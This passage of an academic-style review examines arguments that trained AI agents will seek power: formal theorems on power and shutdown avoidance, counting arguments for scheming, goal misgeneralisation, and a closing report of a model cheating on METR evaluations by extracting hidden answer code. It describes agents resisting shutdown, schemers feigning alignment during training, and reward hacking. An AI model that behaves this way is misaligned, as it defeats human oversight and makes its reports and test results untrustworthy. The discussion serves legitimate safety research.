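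With three or more acts, the chances can be unequal. If all the numbers come from the same bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single known result, another to one of two equally likely results, and a third to one of four, with no results in common. Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%, which match the figures in Gallow's own illustration. Averaging over more results pulls an act's value towards the middle, so it is less likely to be the highest. Gallow proves that each of three acts has at least a 25% chance if no two can lead to the same world.

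This bias doesn't obviously favour any of the means on Bostrom's list. It may even count against cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't know what she would choose once she was cleverer.

### A series of choices

Sia's biases are larger when she makes several choices in a row. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably turn down the first, because it has only a one in ten chance of being the best. The theorems about keeping options open use much the same kind of counting.

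Sia is also more likely than not to keep her present desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose she can choose between two prizes, A and B, if she keeps her desires, but will certainly choose A if she changes them. There are three endings: she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If she is equally likely to rank each of these highest, she keeps her desires in two cases out of three.

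A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so she will probably play. The example is artificial, since staying safe doesn't usually mean having no more decisions to make. But it shows that we can't tell which way the bias points without knowing what the choices are.

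It is also unclear whether the biases favor getting rid of people. Sia might face more choices without humans, because they could switch her off, or fewer, because other thinking agents keep forcing decisions on her. An attack might also leave a lot to chance, since it would depend on how people responded. Even if the biases make an attack more likely, it could still be unlikely. Gallow says that if he were asked for a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but not at all likely to pick either. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

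The weakest part of this analysis is probably the assumption that Sia's opinion of one world is unrelated to her opinion of another. Gallow's worlds include both what Sia does and what results. So calculating a trillion digits of pi after buying more computers and calculating them without buying any are different worlds, and she may love one and hate the other. Gallow's reason is that Sia might resent taking time away from her calculations, and we shouldn't rule that out in advance. But an agent that cared about digits would presumably value the two worlds almost equally. If we treat the values as unrelated, we mostly get agents with strong feelings about buying computers, and the computers' usefulness hardly affects their choices.

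### Whether an agent has a reason to keep its goals

The result about keeping desires assumes that Sia judges the future by the desires she has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals, because giving up a goal isn't a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents her with it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. There was no cake to eat on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had.

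The argument fits a well-known view of instrumental reason, that you must either intend the necessary means to your end or not intend the end. Someone who drops the end meets this requirement just as well as someone who intends the means. Way defends a version of this view in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*.

The best reply comes from a reader in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it. She knows, while she still wants the wall blue, that she will never finish it if she doesn't press the button. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and if she doesn't press the button, she fails to take that means while she still has the goal.

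This seems right for the agents in the formal arguments. An agent that ranks whole futures by its present utility function gives a low score to a future in which it loses interest and leaves the wall half painted. Everitt and colleagues used the same kind of scoring to stop a robot from rewriting its reward function. But an agent could instead judge each day by the goal it had that day. A commenter pointed out that such an agent would want to switch to very easy goals, if it could. Southan replied that the paper makes no prediction about what AIs will do, and he accepted that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. The paper therefore doesn't refute goal preservation for agents that rank futures by their present goals, but it does show that taking the means to one's ends doesn't by itself require ranking futures this way.

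### Three endings and four kinds of power

Tarsney sets this issue aside by assuming that his agents are certain their utilities won't change. He represents an agent's situation as a tree with finitely many branches. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and chance determines it at others, until the agent reaches one of at least three final outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

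His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a random draw that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change a utility function's probability, so the draw favours no outcome over another. The draw can't rule out any range of utility functions. And it must have zero probability of producing an agent that values every outcome equally, because such an agent would in effect have no goals. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

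A kind of power is *weakly convergent* if a random agent, choosing between two positions, is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1. These claims must hold for every draw that meets the conditions.

Suppose the hospital robot can finish the day in the ward, the pharmacy or a cupboard. One corridor leads to the ward and the pharmacy, and another leads to all three. The second corridor gives the robot more power by *inclusion*, because it offers everything the first does and the cupboard as well. A robot that likes the cupboard best will take the second corridor, and any other robot is equally likely to take either. If exact ties between endings never occur, the robot takes the second corridor two times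 in three. Tarsney proves that inclusion is always strictly convergent, but it isn't absolutely convergent, because the extra options may be useless to the agent.

*Interiority* requires the range of lotteries to expand in every direction. Suppose that with a weak battery the robot reaches the ending it aims for 50% of the time, and each of the others 25% of the time. With a strong battery, these figures are 80% and 10%. If the robot values the endings at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is

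0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 with the weak battery, and

0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 with the strong one.

The strong battery also does better for any other values the robot assigns to the endings, unless they are all equal, because it lets the robot move some probability from a worse ending to a better one. So a random agent chooses the strong battery with probability 1, and interiority is absolutely convergent.

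Both of these tests are hard to pass, because most choices close off something that another choice would leave open. Tarsney therefore tries a looser idea, *permuted inclusion*, which disregards which particular outcomes the agent can reach. One position has more power than another if it would include all the other's lotteries once we had swapped the names of some outcomes. Turner and colleagues compared the two lobbies in a similar way. But permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent, as we can see from his counterexample, with the robot's endings as the outcomes:

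| Choice | Ward | Pharmacy | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose option A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose option B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers options A and B. If we swap the names of the ward and the pharmacy, going up becomes the same as option A, so going down gives the robot more power because it also offers option B. But the chance of the cupboard is always 1/6, so the robot goes up if it prefers the ward to the pharmacy and down if it prefers the pharmacy. The two preferences are equally likely.

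Tarsney recovers strict convergence by adding a condition, *permuted interiority*, that requires the renamed lotteries to lie strictly inside the larger set. Even then, some agents will choose the less powerful position because it offers what they want.

### Whether power is useful by definition

Gallow warns that we can easily make power useful by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful to have. But the ability to dance the Macarena without giving anything up is also useful to have, and we shouldn't conclude from this that superintelligent robots will dance the Macarena by default.

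Tarsney's definitions don't mention the agent's own ends, so this isn't quite an objection to them. He admits, though, that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, and gives two reasons why they are still useful. One is that they show an agent may give something up to gain power. Suppose that fetching the strong battery carries some risk of leaving the robot in its least favourite place, which it values at 0. With the numbers above, fetching the battery is worthwhile if the risk is below about 26%, because 0.74 × 0.85 is still slightly more than 0.625. Any agent with goals would accept some risk to gain power in the sense of interiority, which is a stronger result than that extra abilities do no harm when gaining them has no downside.

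His other reason is that the results cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. Survival is one, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could probably get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information is another, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and so loses no lotteries. Tarsney says the connection with money and energy is looser, because the assumption that they help with every possible end is quite an idealisation.

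This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but the results still don't apply widely. The robot was certain to prefer the strong battery only because the battery helped with every ending and ruled none out. If fetching it meant that the robot could no longer finish in the ward, we couldn't use inclusion or interiority to determine which position had more power.

### More resources than what?

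Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different difficulty for Bostrom's argument, which needs the premise that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Promoting a goal seems to mean making it more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. But a job applicant who will get the job unless he does something more, such as asking about the position, should do nothing. Sharadin considers two other baselines, finds counterexamples to both, and concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative.

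In one version of the premise, gathering extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. This isn't very alarming. In the same sense, almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, but we would have to worry only if those were his only choices. It would be alarming if gathering extreme resources rather than *moderate* ones promoted almost any goal, but Sharadin says this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin reaches the same conclusion if promoting a goal means making the world more like one in which the goal is met, since an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which that person has the gum.

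A defender can reply that decision theory doesn't need a theory of promotion, because an expected-utility maximiser compares all its options, moderate and extreme, and Tarsney's results already compare two positions. The defender can also deny that the two chances of getting the gum are exactly equal. A shop might run out or the buyer might drop the coin, and a million dollars could pay for a second buyer to try another shop. If this raised the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, an agent that wanted nothing but gum would prefer the million.

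An agent that would benefit from more resources might still not try to get them. Sharadin distinguishes having resources from pursuing them, even for open-ended goals such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources may always be useful. Pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones, and failure can be worse. In the gum example, an agent that accepted a 1% risk of being stopped to gain 0.09 percentage points would be making a mistake. A superintelligence might be able to get a great deal at almost no risk, and then the defender's reply would succeed. But this is an assumption about its abilities and surroundings, and it doesn't follow from the usefulness of resources.

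### Positions that nobody can rank without knowing the goal

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one an agent would probably choose. With three endings, his proof uses a choice between two positions. In one, the robot can rule out any one ending, which leaves an even chance of each of the other two. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one ending to 60%, which leaves 20% for each of the others.

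Suppose the robot values its favourite ending at 1 and its least favourite at 0. If it is easy to please and also values the middle ending at 1, ruling out the worst ending guarantees it a score of 1, while boosting its favourite gives it 0.8. If it is hard to please and values the middle ending at 0, ruling out an ending gives it 0.5, while boosting its favourite gives it 0.6. Ruling out an ending is the better choice only when the robot values the middle ending at more than a third as much as the best.

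A random draw can meet all of Tarsney's conditions and still produce robots that are almost all easy to please or almost all hard to please. So we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose until we know something about how it got its goals. For the same reason, no single number can measure power for every draw. Turner and colleagues' formula gives a number only after we decide how probable the different goals are.

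### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks the gaps in the ranking may matter less for an agent that could get *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximiser, however easily its goals are satisfied. No agent could be certain of bringing about every outcome, but small changes in probability make only small changes in expected utility, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. This case also matters most for catastrophe, because it comes closest to what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the pursuit of power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

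The prediction is much weaker in a crowded world like ours. Tarsney points out that even the most powerful people today can't hope for anything like absolute power, and that seeking power typically carries great risks and rules out a quiet private life.

Like Cohen's reward-seeking agent, an agent with a real chance of total control still has to weigh the risk of *trying* for it, so how easy the agent is to please matters again. Suppose there are 100 possible endings, all equally likely if the robot leaves things alone. If it tries for total control, it gets its favourite ending if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails. A robot that is equally happy with 99 of the endings already has a 99% chance of a good one, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. A robot that cares about only one ending has a 1% chance of getting it by waiting, so it should try if its chance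 of success is above 1%. Tarsney allows for this by making exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power would mean giving up a lot. But these exceptions are large, since for any chance of success between 1% and 99%, we can't predict what the robot will do without knowing what kind of goal it has.

The agent must also care only about where it ends up. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be so averse to seeking power that it would turn down any amount, in which case no kind of power would be absolutely convergent. He suggests that strict convergence might still hold, because an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. That is reasonable in the absence of any knowledge about the agent, but it no longer holds if developers have trained the agent to avoid seeking power, with some success.

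Lastly, an agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. He finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the formal analysis to others. Whether an AI would compete with us for power depends on what it wanted, and Tarsney offers no argument that real agents' goals will resemble a random draw.

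## From most possible goals to the goals a trained agent has

The hospital robot does best to stay on under 18 of the 24 ways to assign rewards to its four endings, but this gives a particular robot a 75% chance of staying on only if training is equally likely to produce each of the 24. If training makes each of the 6 assignments that favour switching off 30 times as likely as each of the other 18, the chance of staying on is 18/(18 + 180), or about 9%. If each of the 18 is instead 30 times as likely as each of the 6, the chance is about 99%.

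Getting from "most goals favour staying on" to "our robot will probably stay on" also requires the premise that training produces the two kinds of goal in roughly the same proportions as the count. The conclusion can still hold if this premise is somewhat false. If three times as many goals favour staying on, the robot will probably stay on unless training makes the average shutdown-friendly goal more than three times as likely as the average goal of the other kind. If 500 times as many do, that factor has to exceed 500. Even a very large majority doesn't make the premise unnecessary, because the theorems don't limit how strongly training can favour some goals over others.

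### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad adds that even a sound prediction about shutdown would not be a prediction of the catastrophe people fear. Power could help with many goals without many agents pursuing it, and the argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the still stronger claim that many agents would probably pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He makes three objections to using the work of Turner and colleagues to support this claim.

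Thorstad calls one of them premise shifting. A tendency to resist shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try to. Someone might argue that an agent keeps the most options open by taking as many resources as possible, both to use them and to stop people from using them to limit its options. Thorstad answers with Gallow's point that getting rid of people might leave the agent with fewer choices, and adds that an agent could like having options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

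This objection leaves defenders of the argument some room, because Thorstad accepts that it would work if agents regarded the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. The agent in the shutdown theorem comes fairly close to this. It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so a technician who might switch it off in a hundred years is as much of a problem as one who might do so now. But the theorem doesn't establish two other things the argument needs, which are that people would remain a threat to the agent for as long as they had any power, and that the agent could remove the threat at an acceptable risk.

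### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that designers could apparently remove the problem by changing the states available to the agent. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Every state there is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options anywhere else the agent could go. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

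Suppose a software update replaces the hospital robot's "off" with ten sleep modes. The motors stop in all of them, and the modes differ only in a trivial computation that the processor runs. Before the update, the robot favoured "off" in one case out of four. Now it has 13 possible endings, and if it is equally likely to rank any of them highest, it favours a sleep mode in 10 cases out of 13, or about 77%. Yet nothing important has changed, because the staff find the same motionless robot as before.

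A defender of the count can accept this result, but then we could remove the danger by telling our agents about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sleep modes are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this answer. But it gives up the method of counting states as if an agent valued each one independently, and that method is why few agents seemed likely to prefer shutdown.

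One could reply that many goals might concern the differences between the ward and the pharmacy, whereas hardly any concern the colour of imaginary sheep. If we count only the differences that an agent might plausibly care about, the robot again favours "on" by three to one. This seems sensible, but it relies on a view about what agents care about, which the count was supposed to do without. Somebody else could treat the ward, the pharmacy and the charging bay as one outcome, because the robot has finished work in all three, and the count would then be one to one.

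### Values an agent could easily have had

The proofs work by swapping the values an agent gives to different outcomes. Thorstad's remaining objection is that such swaps are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He thinks the natural way to make the swaps relevant is to say that an agent with shutdown-friendly values got them by luck, since slightly different training could easily have produced rearranged ones.

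Thorstad tests this on himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts. Helping ranks highest in 6 of them and a crime ranks highest in the other 18, the same proportions as for the robot. But his upbringing did not produce his values at random, so nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of growing up to be a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not make that any likelier.

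This is persuasive against anyone who relies on the count alone. But Thorstad goes further. He says that a superintelligent agent would reliably conclude that switching itself off would be better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and its capacity for moral learning were far from perfect. That is a claim about how well training selects values, and he supports it mainly by analogy with people. He admits that it's hard to assess how easily an agent could have had other values in a model that leaves out training, so critics and defenders of the count are both guessing about what training does.

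### Networks that should have failed

A dispute about a related argument gives some evidence about how training selects goals. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, sets out a counting argument for expecting training to produce schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training to gain power later. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so other things being equal we should expect to get a schemer.

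Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, parody the counting argument. A neural network that learns the real pattern in its training data has to compute something fairly specific, while one that memorises the data can do anything on new examples. Far more functions memorise than learn the pattern, so by the same reasoning we should expect networks to memorise and fail on everything new.

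They discuss a network that other researchers trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that give the right answer to all 992, whatever they output for the rest, has more than 430 million digits. The network learned to add, even though the share of these functions that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to calculate.

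Networks that fit their training data but fail on new data do exist, so their absence can't explain why ordinary training produces networks that do well on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of them had internal settings quite close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5% on new data.

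So training can produce a particular result even when the alternatives outnumber it by far more than 500 to one. We can't conclude that it will always produce the result we want. Addition is a simple pattern, and training seems to favour simple patterns, but "do what the hospital wants" may not be simple in the same way.

### Three ways to draw a line across a circle

Belrose and Pope blame the failure on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. In other cases, the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. For example, if we list only "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", every event has a 50% chance.

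An online essay, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and a random straight line runs from one point on the circle to another. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two end points at random, the probability is 1/3.
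- If we choose a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the line through that point at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats its own possibilities equally, and we have no better reason to call one of them *the* random method than another. A similar problem arises with the hospital robot. The chance that it favours "off" is 1/4 if we count its endings, 1/2 if we count only "on" and "off", and 10/13 after the update with the sleep modes.

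A reader of the essay objected that the choice of method hardly matters, because goals that are good for people make up a tiny share of almost any list unless we build in a preference for them. The reply offered a counterexample from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce something with legs. Yet legs were easy to select for, and clever animals commonly have them. We don't know whether "doesn't kill us" is similarly easy to select for. The essay grants that counting is some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the list is from how developers really train systems, which is probably about right.

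### A weaker kind of counting

Carlsmith relies little on the strict version of the argument and prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument. According to this argument, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn a high reward, so we should give that possibility substantial weight unless we have some further reason to think training avoids them. He calls this "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope think it fails for the same reason as the strict version, since there also seem to be lots of ways for a model to memorise its training data.

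In a reply to them, Carlsmith asks us to imagine that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that last week he chose between a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but that tells us little about where he ate. Similarly, a mistaken guess that networks would memorise tells us little about scheming unless whatever prevents memorising also prevents scheming. It might not, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout, unlike a network that adds correctly in training and then writes nonsense.

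This seems to me a fair defence of uncertainty, but it doesn't support a high probability. Carlsmith agrees, and says that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh the count. He would rather people look for that evidence than argue about indifference.

Another reply, from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is that Belrose and Pope should count the ways of building a system rather than the things it could do. Suppose every program is 100 binary digits long. If the rule for adding takes up 20 of them, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs add. If memorising the examples takes up 60 digits, only 2⁴⁰ programs memorise them, however they behave on other inputs. Counting this way therefore implies that networks will learn to add, so the parody fails.

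The same kind of count might still favour schemers. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, points out that a helpful system has to use some of its digits to specify helpfulness, while a schemer can have whatever goal the leftover digits specify. The schemer needs digits for planning and deception too, but Byrnes says that anyone worried about very powerful AI has already assumed that the system has those abilities. However, nobody can do this count for a real neural network. Belrose objects that training adjusts the numbers in a network of fixed structure and size, rather than searching through programs of different lengths.

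Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained systems will have anything like a slot for a goal, which could be filled in many ways without changing the rest of the system. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second model considers least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect the system to find plans that merely fool the second model, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, and not the blackmail one might predict if it could consider enough plans. On their view, "goal" is our name for a pattern in what a system does. Carlsmith replies that people sometimes have goals in a stronger sense. For example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to be there and can see that the ticket will get him there. If an AI plans as people do, we still have to ask which goals training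 gives it.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming for a model somewhat more capable than humans, with coherent goals and an understanding of its own situation, trained by the usual methods on varied, long tasks. The 0.1% looks too confident, because rejecting the arguments for scheming justifies a figure that low only if scheming was very improbable without them. Carlsmith also says that scheming is far from the only concern, because a model that never schemes could still deceive people to get reward.

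### Counting only the goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind try to account for training when counting possible goals. They first exclude every goal that conflicts with how the agent behaved in training, and call the remaining goals the training-compatible goal set. A goal belongs to this set if, in every situation that came up in training, the trained agent takes the best action by that goal's standards.

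Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end would behave identically there, and both goals are in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramár then put the agent in a situation it has never seen. One action leads to a shutdown state, which the agent visits once before the run ends. The other actions lead to new states, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. Since none of these states came up in training, we can rearrange their rewards in any way and the goal will still fit the training perfectly.

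Suppose the hospital moves its robot to a new wing with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth ten visits, counting from the moment of arrival. Take a goal that gives 10 points for shutdown and 0.6, 0.3 and 0 points per visit for the three rooms. The best room is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the 10 with the reward for any one of the rooms, that room is worth 100 points and the robot stays on. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore yields three goals that favour staying on, so at least three-quarters of the goals in the set favour staying on. With n rooms, the minimum fraction is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 rooms.

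Krakovna and Kramár list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The world has a finite number of states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future, meaning that its discount factor is high enough.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

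The assumption about negative rewards matters more than one might expect. If the robot lost a point for every step spent in a room and nothing for shutting down, it would switch itself off immediately. But the result depends mostly on the assumptions that the goal is chosen at random and that none of the new situations came up in training. Suppose the hospital had trained its robot a thousand times in the old building to shut down whenever a technician asked. If shutdown in the new wing counts as a new state, that training has no influence under the theorem. If it counts as the same state as before, the theorem doesn't apply, because the state came up in training.

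### Whether the theorem answers Thorstad

Thorstad cites Krakovna and Kramár's paper but does not analyse it, though he expects many of his remarks to carry over to later theorems. He is right about premise shifting, because the theorem still covers only shutdown, not taking control. Dreamland is also still a problem. If we turn shutdown into ten sleep modes that the robot can stay in, those modes count as states it can return to, and by the same kind of counting most goals in the set now favour going to sleep.

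The theorem does better against the charge of inertness. Thorstad complained that Turner and colleagues left training out, and Krakovna and Kramár include some of it. But after using training to rule out the goals that don't fit, they assume the agent's goal is chosen at random from the rest, and Thorstad doubts that it is. Relatedly, Tarsney thinks that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings can give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

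Turner himself objected that we already know that assuming a random choice is a poor guide to real networks. He had studied a network that controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner region. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for that corner and looked for cheese more keenly once it was there. Turner had predicted roughly this before seeing the tests. A random choice from the training-compatible set would almost never have produced this behavior, because nearly all the goals in the set have nothing to do with cheese or the corner in a new maze.

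Krakovna agreed that we can't generally use the set to predict what a network will do in a new situation. She claims only that we may be able to predict that an agent will seek power even if we can't say which goal it has. She expects motives like the mouse's to lead to some power-seeking too. That is possible, but the reason to believe it would be that power is useful for those particular motives, not her theorem. She also accepted that learning a goal from the set is a strong assumption, and said the work was not meant to cover language models.

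### Turner's second thoughts

Turner and Tadepalli published their theorem in 2022 and warned that retargetable training procedures might eventually produce agents that seek power over people. In his exchange with Krakovna, Turner said he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and would "sometimes fantasize about retracting one or both papers". He thought calling reward functions "goals" had made readers worse at reasoning about real systems.

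By March 2024 he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers that made them. He had also become worried that lobbyists and activists in Washington were basing proposals on unsound arguments. He thought the prominent counting arguments for scheming give practically no evidence that a model trained on text and then lightly on people's ratings will become dangerous on its own.

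Turner hasn't found a mistake in the proofs, but he no longer thinks that optimal behaviour for a reward function tells us much about trained networks. He has said that the theorems may still yield interesting conclusions about utilities that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. He also doesn't think AI is safe, and worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, about competitive pressure to automate decisions, and about misuse by states. His change of mind therefore counts against one way of basing a forecast on the theorems. It carries some weight because he had as much reason as anyone to want that inference to hold.

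### Bad goals without counting

Some reasons to expect bad goals don't involve counting. Designers can reward the wrong thing, which is called reward misspecification. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but earned its reward for how few dry ones were visible, so it put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but earned its reward for the height of the red block when it let go, so it turned the red block on its end and dropped it.

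An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as in CoinRun, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in a place with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept chopping as fast as it could in new places until no forest was left.

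*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) bases an argument about power on such failures. It argues that very capable systems will probably develop some misaligned goals with a broad scope, and that training would then strengthen these goals rather than remove them. Like a schemer, a system with such a goal behaves well until it can tell that training is over, so it earns a high reward, which reinforces the goal that led it to behave well. This argument depends on a claim about which goals arise early in training, but it doesn't assume that they are a random sample of possible goals.

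Carlsmith takes a similar view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He grants that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways, since developers would deliberately train against it, which did not happen in evolution. He still expects that, by default, systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will act on the incentive to seek power.

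Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned without threatening anyone. Misalignment would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if the agent cared far too little about people losing control, or cared so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh their loss. He says that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to this, and that many involve very simple systems.

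He is right about the examples, but how much harm a mistaken goal does depends partly on what the agent can do. The agent that cut down every tree would have been making the same mistake whether its forest was a few squares on a screen or the Amazon, but we can't see a catastrophic version of that mistake in small systems.

### What a model's moral answers show

Thorstad is optimistic mainly because language models understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives tumours to everyone alive to run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. He asked whether it would consider infecting people if it were a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It refused, because the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. It also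 explained why someone playing the game with the chests shouldn't just hoard keys.

This is quite a strong answer to Russell's example. His machine goes wrong because it takes a badly worded instruction literally, and a system that understands the purpose of the instruction has no need to do that. Thorstad adds that misgeneralisation should become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations, and CoinRun provides some support for this. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, placing the coin randomly in just a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem, even though a vast number of strange goals would still have fitted the training.

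But someone had to notice that the coin was always in the same place. To distinguish between the goals that matter most, developers would need a situation in which an agent could really take control and get away with it, and they can't safely include that in training. They can include imitations of it, but these help only if the agent can't tell the difference or if the difference doesn't affect what it does.

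The conversation with GPT-4o is also weaker evidence about goals than about understanding. A model can understand why infecting people is wrong without caring about it, much as a fraudster can pass an ethics exam. Byrnes's comment gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that a system able to scheme does best to give the right answers until training is over, whatever its goal. Such a system would therefore have answered Thorstad's question just as well.

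Byrnes says that such scheming was far beyond the agents that played CoinRun, and he isn't sure that it's a good way to think about today's language models either. If we dismiss every good answer as a trick, we can't learn anything from what models say. It is more reasonable to conclude that a good answer is evidence against a bad goal when a system is too weak or too disorganised to fake one, and that this evidence gets weaker as systems become more capable of faking. To find out how a model's moral understanding affects its behaviour, we have to watch it act when it has tools and something to gain.

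## What trained systems have done

Language models now work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person hours, and an automatic test often determines whether they have succeeded. An agent that aims to do the task and one that aims to pass the test behave alike until there is a way to pass without doing the task. Several recent models have found such ways, and some have put great effort into looking for them.

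### Passing without doing the task

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It was trying to measure the length of task the model could complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

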